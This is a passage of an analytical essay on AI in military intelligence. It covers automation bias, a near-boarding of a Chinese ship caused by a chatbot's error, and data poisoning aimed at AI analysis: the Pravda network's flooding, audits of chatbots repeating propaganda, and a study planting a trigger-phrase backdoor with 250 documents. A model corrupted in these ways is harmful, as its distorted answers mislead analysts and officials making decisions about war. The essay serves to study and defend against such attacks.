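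A boarding would then have produced more evidence that officials could easily misread. China would have denied the charge, but the denial would have changed few minds in Washington because a guilty government would deny it too. US officials could have read silence as embarrassment. Beijing, knowing that the ship carried no nuclear parts, might reasonably have concluded that Washington had invented a pretext, since hardly anyone in Beijing would have guessed that an analyst had trusted a chatbot.

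The Chinese reaction in September was calm. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who treated the episode as a technical failure and called for joint mechanisms to stop such failures from becoming crises. But by then CNN had already explained the error, nobody had boarded the ship, and President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September, so this restraint is weak evidence of what Beijing would have done in the spring.

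### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The analyst's mistake looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking once the output is available. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a user acts on wrong advice, as the analyst did, from errors of omission, in which a user does nothing because the machine gave no alert. Israeli leaders made something close to an error of omission in October 1973, when the silence of their switched-off listening devices reassured them.

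The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, or discounting advice because a machine gave it, even when the machine has the better record. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf in July 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew believed it was a fighter descending towards them. Stress explains the crew's error at least as well as distrust of computers does, since they may have misread the display without consciously rejecting it.

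If CNN's account is right, the commanders in 2026 showed neither tendency. They believed what they took to be an ordinary report by a human analyst, so any suspicion they had of AI did not affect their judgment.

### What the experiments measured

To measure automation bias, researchers have to separate trust in machines from trust in advice in general. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They used representative samples in seven countries, including the United States, Japan and France, and surveyed urban adults in China and Russia. Respondents identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

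People trust an algorithm too much when they abandon a correct answer for its wrong one, and too little when they keep a wrong answer despite its correct advice. If 30 out of 100 people gave up a correct answer when an algorithm misled them, and 25 out of 100 did so when a human analyst misled them, only the difference of five would be evidence that people trust algorithms more than human analysts.

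Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the researchers had made the adviser sound.

This pattern is worrying for the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy aimed to give three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading models. Many of them will have gone from no experience with AI to a little, the level at which people in the survey were most inclined to defer to it.

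To test whether military people would do better, Kahn and colleagues gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Officers may defer to machines because battle is fast and they know their own limits, or they may be careful because their training covers AI and they expect to use such systems when lives are at stake. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust than the public, and they matched their reliance on the algorithm more closely to its quality.

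With samples of this size, if each person gave one yes-or-no answer, the two groups would have to differ by about eight percentage points before the gap stood out from chance. Selection and timing also weaken the conclusion that West Point's training made the difference. Only 45% of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited took part, in return for a tiny course bonus, and those who volunteer for a study on judgement may be more careful than the rest. The public answered earlier, when chatbots were less familiar than in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible.

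The design may also understate automation bias in real work. Every respondent had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so they had a position of their own to defend. But the analyst in 2026 apparently went to the chatbot for the answer.

In surveys of US national security experts, Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that respondents were less likely to act on intelligence when AI had analysed it. Deciding whether to act is closer to a leader's problem than identifying a target, since it requires judging a report that someone else prepared. The finding also suggests that AI could sometimes make crises calmer, because officials who doubt an AI warning may wait for more evidence. That doubt would be harmful if the AI had correctly warned of an imminent attack.

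### Why cautious experts could still send a boarding party

The experts in Lin-Greenberg's surveys knew that AI had analysed the intelligence, but the commanders in the spring apparently did not. A preference for human analysis would not have protected commanders who thought a human had done the analysis, so the near-boarding does not necessarily contradict Lin-Greenberg's results.

The people who write AI-assisted reports will also tend to trust AI more than survey respondents do, because an analyst who distrusts chatbots does not ask one about a manifest. Their confidence then passes to readers who might have been sceptical. Analysts in wartime face pressure to hurry that survey respondents do not. CNN's sources warned that demands for faster intelligence could lead analysts to accept a machine's conclusions without enough checking.

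Individual experts can also make mistakes even if experts are, on average, more cautious about AI analysis. Suppose 60 out of 100 experts would have sent the boarding party based on a human analyst's report, and 45 would have done so if the same report were clearly labeled as AI-generated.

A label stating that AI wrote the report would have helped in this case if it had made officials look at the raw intelligence sooner. But if all AI-written reports were labeled, readers averse to algorithms would discount good reports along with bad ones, and once most reports carried the label, it would no longer help readers identify the ones that need attention. Marking how each claim was reached would be more useful, because "the manifest lists vacuum pumps" and "a chatbot inferred that the pumps are for uranium enrichment" call for different amounts of trust, even in the same paragraph.

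### Whether experience cures over-trust

Horowitz argues that automation bias is worst when a tool is new and people overrate it, and that their trust should fall to a more realistic level as they see it fail. The nine-country survey fits this argument, since bias was greatest among people with a little knowledge rather than among experts. If he is right, the ship report comes from an early and unusually dangerous period.

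Some evidence points the other way. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People have little reason to check a tool that rarely fails. Crews still overrated the American Patriot air-defence system after it had been in service for almost twenty years. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and a Pentagon review found that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software.

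People can over-trust a better aid more and still make fewer mistakes. If an aid is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch 70% of the errors, 6% of its answers are errors that go uncaught. If a better aid is wrong 1% of the time and its users catch only 10% of the errors, that figure falls to 0.9%. The better aid is safer overall, but its remaining errors reach commanders almost unquestioned. That is a good exchange for routine work, but it may not be for a decision that could start a war.

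Whether experience helps probably depends on how quickly users learn that they were wrong. An operator identifying aircraft in training finds out within minutes. An analyst who accepts a chatbot's view that Beijing will back down may wait years to find out, or never find out because the government decides not to test that view. The tools also change too fast for experience to build up. Under the Pentagon's order to adopt new models within 30 days of release, an analyst's sense of where one model fails may soon be out of date, and the early period Horowitz describes could begin again several times a year.

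People also defer to language models on simple tasks. Defense One (2026) describes research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", their term for users spending less and less time examining a chatbot's answers. They gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers and secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. Compared with people working alone, those with access to the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also raised their confidence, even after errors. The participants were not intelligence analysts, but their puzzles were easier to check than an estimate of a foreign government's intentions.

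### Groupthink and loss of skill

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a group's suppression of doubts to preserve agreement. AI could encourage it without anyone feeling pressure to conform. Analysts in five agencies could agree about a Chinese ship only because they had all asked the same model. A sycophantic model would make this worse by restating each team's existing view more confidently.

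The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave 991 people either a capable language-model assistant or a weaker one and asked them to forecast real events. Those with the better assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. The researchers found no consistent evidence that shared advice had worsened the group's combined forecast by making individuals too alike. But the experiment covered only a handful of questions, and people who use one model every day for years may converge more.

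Experienced analysts may also stop using the judgement they need for unusual cases. Defense One quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage the "gut feeling" strategies essential for identifying rare exceptions. Intuition has a mixed record in the cases here. Stanislav Petrov correctly judged in 1983 that a satellite warning was false, but Galtieri's mistaken confidence about Britain was also instinctive. Analysts' skill is worth preserving even if intuition is no better than a model, because someone has to be able to notice when the model is wrong.

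The clearest measurement of lost skill comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced an AI detection aid, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. A few months after, they found one in 22.4% of patients examined without the aid. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If intelligence analysts lose skill in a similar way, they will be least able to check chatbots' work when their agencies have come to depend on it.

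### Remedies with evidence

Training helps somewhat. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid, and let some of them experience its rare failures during practice. Those people checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some risk remained. The experiment was small, but it tested whether training caused the improvement, whereas the West Point comparison could only show that trained people did better. An intelligence agency could do the same by planting known errors in practice reports and telling analysts afterwards which ones they had missed.

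In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures to make people think before they see the machine's answer, such as asking for their own decision first, reduced over-reliance more than simply showing the AI's reasons. Users most disliked the versions that worked best, so busy analysts would probably skip the step unless their software required it.

The incident supports checking AI analysis against the original sources. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the same thing to the Global Times, calling it a traditional discipline of intelligence work. Checking takes time, and saving time was the reason for using AI, but a commander does not have to check everything equally. Reviewing the raw evidence for each of 340 strikes a day would be very hard, while boarding a Chinese ship is rare enough for someone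 to read the manifest.

An estimate of resolve cannot be checked against a record like a ship's manifest. A reviewer who is told that Beijing will back down can only trace the claim to the statements, deployments and past conduct behind it, ask which of these a machine selected or interpreted, and have someone who has not seen the machine's answer judge the same material.

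## False signals and poisoned data aimed at AI analysis

A reviewer can trace a claim about Beijing back to the statements and deployments behind it, but an adversary may have staged them because it expected AI to analyse them. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) points out that armed forces now use AI to analyse large amounts of data, which makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. Brenner also lists corrupted data and spoofing (feeding a system false inputs) among the reasons AI may fail to prevent strategic surprise.

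### Staging, flooding and corrupting

An adversary that wants to change a program's estimate of its resolve can stage behaviour, flood the sources the program reads, or corrupt the data used to train it.

Staged behaviour leaves the data accurate. Hamas really was quiet before October 2023, but analysts misread what the quiet meant.

Flooding works on a language model that searches the web before it answers, a step called retrieval. The model builds its answer from the pages it finds, so someone who publishes enough pages on a subject may get some of their content into the answer. The operator can remove the effect by blocking the sites.

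Corrupted training data does more lasting harm. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that nobody can correct like entries in a database. A developer who discovers that a model has learned false material may have to retrain it, which is very expensive.

Data poisoning is an attempt to change a model's output by planting material in the data it learns from or consults. The term covers both flooding and corrupted training data. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) contrasts it with ordinary propaganda, which has to reach and persuade a person. With poisoning, the reader may see the falsehood only as a line in a machine's summary and never learn its source.

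Hershkovitz distinguishes attacks that make a model generally unreliable, attacks that distort its answers on a chosen subject, and backdoors, which stay dormant until a particular trigger appears. An adversary hiding its resolve would benefit most from distorting answers on one subject, because the model could pass every general test and still be wrong about whether that adversary would fight. A backdoor would let the adversary prepare the distortion long before a crisis.

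In a 2018 demonstration, researchers added poisoned records to the data behind a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. This changed the doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93%. A statistical model that scores an adversary's resolve could be the same kind, but it would have far fewer past cases to learn from, so each false case would affect the results more.

Hershkovitz also warns that people and models learn from the same sources, such as Wikipedia. An analyst who checks a model's answer may therefore confirm it using the same corrupted article the answer came from.

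### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt at flooding is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It started in April 2022. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024.

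The network's sites have few readers. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, so researchers suspect that the network publishes for machines. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard does not describe Dougan as running the network, so his claim is evidence only that people in Moscow had the idea of influencing AI this way.

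NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, its staff asked an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a question written as if by someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no real answer. President Volodymyr Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban when asked why he had done so.

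In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a second group of researchers found a much smaller effect. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly while cautioning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

The two audits found that chatbots linked to the network at similar rates (12% of answers in NewsGuard's audit) but repeated its false claims at different rates. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning, and a third of its questions were attempts to elicit disinformation. It also tested six more chatbots and did not publish results for each one, so outsiders can't recalculate the misinformation rate for the four that both groups tested.

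The second group also disputed the cause. If the network had "groomed" the models, its pages should have appeared in answers to all sorts of questions, but they appeared almost only when a question concerned an obscure detail that few other sites had covered. The researchers call these gaps data voids and recommend filling them with better journalism. They describe their study as preliminary and could not fully rule out that some of the false answers were hallucinations.

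This finding is reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot ordinary questions about the news, but an intelligence analyst asks narrower ones, such as whether a particular brigade has refused orders or whether a minister's family has left the capital. Reputable outlets will rarely have covered these, and an adversary that invents the story can be sure that nobody else has reported it. Data voids may therefore suit an adversary trying to distort estimates of its resolve.

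Later audits suggest the problem has persisted. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test from April 2026 in which the free version of Claude repeated false claims in three of 20 answers to typical questions about pro-Russian claims, and in four of 20 about pro-Iranian claims. NewsGuard presents the Russian result as a sharp increase because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4% of answers to similar questions in seven earlier audits. With only 20 answers, though, the true rate for the Russian questions could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

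Two of the Russian claims concerned Ukraine's will to fight. One was that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the river Tisza to escape the draft, but Ukrainian officials count 70 deaths on all the country's borders in four years. The other was that, according to a French magazine, 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted while receiving medical treatment in France, but the magazine had not reported this. A Western adviser who believed both claims would think Ukraine much closer to collapse than it is, so this kind of flooding can distort estimates of a third country's resolve as well as Russia's.

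In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested AI models on claims from a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group and is under American and EU sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of answers from five models rejected or debunked the claims in some way, while 16.6% could have served as propaganda. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without disclosing the sanctions. These answers are a particular problem for analysts, who can't discount a source without knowing what it is. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model it has since retired.

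### What has reached the training data

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they can't show whether the false claims had also entered the models' training. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains roughly two billion items, so even if all 40,000 had been in one release, they would have made up about one item in 50,000.

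DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. The largest suitable model it could examine, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a training cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its material. When given the opening sentence of an older article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Being in the archive therefore doesn't guarantee that a page ends up in a model, because developers filter what they collect. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true.

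Hershkovitz is inconsistent. He calls attacks on the stages of training "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs", yet writes that the Pravda network "successfully poisons AI training data". His evidence for the second statement comes largely from DFRLab's March 2025 investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. It includes more than 1,900 links to the network on Wikipedia, in 44 languages, and chatbots that repeated the network's content without a warning. The links show that the material was in a place where developers collect training data, but the chatbots' answers could have come from a web search rather than from training data.

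Small amounts of poisoned data may be enough to change a model's behavior. In an October 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents, less than 0.001% of the training data, could plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. Making a model conclude that a government is bluffing would probably be harder, since thousands of honest documents about that government would contradict the claim.

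Models have also become better at rejecting known falsehoods. In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language published a test of 60 models on 75 questions about Russian propaganda. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 95.2. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the best model released in 2024 scored 73.1, which would place it in the bottom third of the 2026 models. Another Claude model graded the answers, which may have favoured Claude, although disinformation experts validated the grader. The models also had no web access, so the test measured only what they had learned in training. In NewsGuard's April audit, Claude repeated false claims it had found on the web.

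### No public case of a changed estimate

No public case shows that poisoned data changed a government's estimate of an adversary's resolve. Two of Hershkovitz's four main examples are researchers' demonstrations, and the other two are the Pravda network and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. In Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, the analyst Mark Ginsberg, who thinks the danger is serious, says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

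The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that such poisoning has never happened. A government that discovered it would have good reason to keep quiet, and many governments might not discover it, because detection is poor. Hershkovitz reports that when fewer than 1% of the training examples are poisoned, many of the best detectors do little better than chance. Military lawyers already treat poisoning as something their own side might do. A contributor to Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) notes that the site has discussed the domestic legal authority for American data poisoning operations.

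### When faking pays

Suppose a government uses a model to decide which of 100 possible adversaries to press. Ten are firm and would fight, and ninety are weak and would give way. The model uses one indicator, whether the adversary has moved troops to the disputed border. In the past, all ten firm states moved troops, as did ten weak ones for unrelated reasons, so half of the states that moved troops were firm. With B = 1 and C = 4, as before, pressing is worthwhile only if the chance of a fight is below 20%. The government therefore leaves alone any state that has moved troops and presses the rest, all of which give way.

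The adversaries then learn about the indicator. Being pressed lowers a weak state's payoff by 6 and moving troops lowers it by 2, so a bluff that prevents the pressure leaves the state 4 better off. The more weak states bluff, the less leaders can infer from a troop movement.

| Weak states that move troops | Share of states moving troops that are firm | Expected value of pressing one |
|---|---|---|
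| 10 | 50% | −1.5 |
| 40 | 20% | 0 |
| 90 | 10% | +0.5 |

If the government doesn't notice the change, faking works for every weak state. The model keeps estimating a 50% chance of a fight, so the government leaves alone ninety states that would have given way. If the government does notice, faking works only until about 40 weak states do it. Beyond that point, the government does better by pressing even states that have moved troops, and the bluffers lose 2 and gain nothing.

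The firm states then suffer too. If all ninety weak states bluff, a government that knows this will press all one hundred, because the ten firm states' genuine troop movements look exactly like bluffs, and those ten will fight. Similarly, analysts who know that a government floods the internet with threats may discount a sincere one, as American officials discounted Zhou Enlai's in 1950.

The indicator stays informative if a weak state would lose more by faking it than it would gain. If moving troops meant a loss of 8, a weak state would not accept that to avoid a loss of 6, but a firm state would accept it to avoid a war in which it would lose 30. Jervis's indices depend on a loss between those two amounts. A deployment may fall in that range, but posting another article on another website takes almost no money or effort, so an aid that estimates resolve partly from the volume of online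 text relies on a signal that is easy to fake.

A firm state can also feign weakness by leaving its troops in barracks. If two of the ten firm states did so while ten weak states moved troops, 80 weak states and two firm ones would not have moved. The model would put the chance of firmness among them at 2.4% and recommend applying pressure. Feigning weakness is easier than bluffing, since it mostly consists of doing nothing, and it leaves no odd activity for a program to detect. But a state that looks weak invites pressure, so this deception suits a government preparing a surprise attack, as Egypt was in 1973, and not one that wants its neighbours to leave it alone.

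### Whether more fog makes war less likely

*The Fog of AI* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) makes a pessimistic case about AI's effect on deterrence. Armed forces already use AI to analyse satellite images and assess adversaries' capabilities, and the results inform recommendations about using force. Deterrence works only if a state convinces its adversary that it is willing and able to inflict unacceptable harm, and AI's growing influence on government decisions complicates that. For example, if a program does part of the assessing, it may miss an adversary's real threat and register a staged one.

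Edward Geist, who wrote a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In Lonergan's summary, he argues that AI may help the side hiding its weapons more than the side searching for them. A government considering a disarming nuclear strike has to find almost all the enemy's weapons first. If the enemy has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker can find 98% of them, one survives. If AI-aided decoys and concealment cut that to 80%, ten survive, and the attacker has much more to fear. Geist calls AI a potential "fog of war machine" and thinks the fog could allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

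Geist argues that uncertainty about whether an attacker can destroy the other side's weapons encourages caution. Uncertainty about whether the other side would use its weapons does not reliably encourage caution, because in the troop example it led the government to press ten states that would fight. Geist's argument also depends on the attacker knowing that it can't see everything. An attacker that mistook 50 convincing decoys for the real launchers would be wrongly confident that it had found the other side's weapons.

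Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that a Special Operations leader expects the fog to do more harm than good. This is a practitioner's judgement, and no experiment has yet tested it against Geist's view.

### Defences

Hershkovitz recommends recording provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from, who handled it and how it changed. Cryptographic signatures can also prove that nobody has altered a satellite image since the satellite took it. Such records are hard to keep for billions of web pages, and they establish only the data's origin and history, so an authenticated photograph of a staged deployment would still be misleading.

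Some developers already filter training data by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions. NewsGuard doubts that blocking the network is enough, because the network keeps adding sites and its claims originate elsewhere.

Filtering out propaganda can also remove evidence of an adversary's resolve. A filter that excluded all Russian state media would have excluded the article that RIA Novosti published too early in February 2022, which revealed what Moscow expected. An intelligence agency would do better to keep propaganda, label it and let analysts decide what it reveals.

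Checking a claim against several sources helps only if the sources are independent. According to Marchl and colleagues, the Pravda network published 6.3 million articles in 2025 repeating 115 false claims, or about 55,000 per claim. A program that counted articles would rate each claim as overwhelmingly confirmed unless it also traced the articles to their single source.

Requiring separate indicators also makes deception less worthwhile. In the troop example, a weak state gave up 2 to avoid losing 6. If the model required four indicators and the state had to give up 2 to fake each one, bluffing would mean giving up 8 and would no longer be worthwhile. AI could help because a program can watch many more indicators than a person can. But the indicators have to be independent, because an adversary that could satisfy all four with one exercise would give up 2 only once.

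The Estonian benchmark shows how to test a model for planted claims, but only for claims that the testers already know about. Ginsberg complains that the Pentagon's current tests look for harmful answers and not for signs that hostile material has influenced a model. Analysts could test for that by asking an aid the same question with and without access to the web. If its estimate of the chance that Ukraine will keep fighting is 70% without the web and 40% with it, they should read the pages that lowered the estimate. Those pages may contain real news or the network's stories about deserters.

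None of this catches staged behaviour, since nothing in the data is false. An agency can try to counter staging by hiding which indicators its model weighs, as the KGB hid its list of warning signs. This is harder if the agency relies on a commercial model, because an adversary can ask the same model how it judges resolve.
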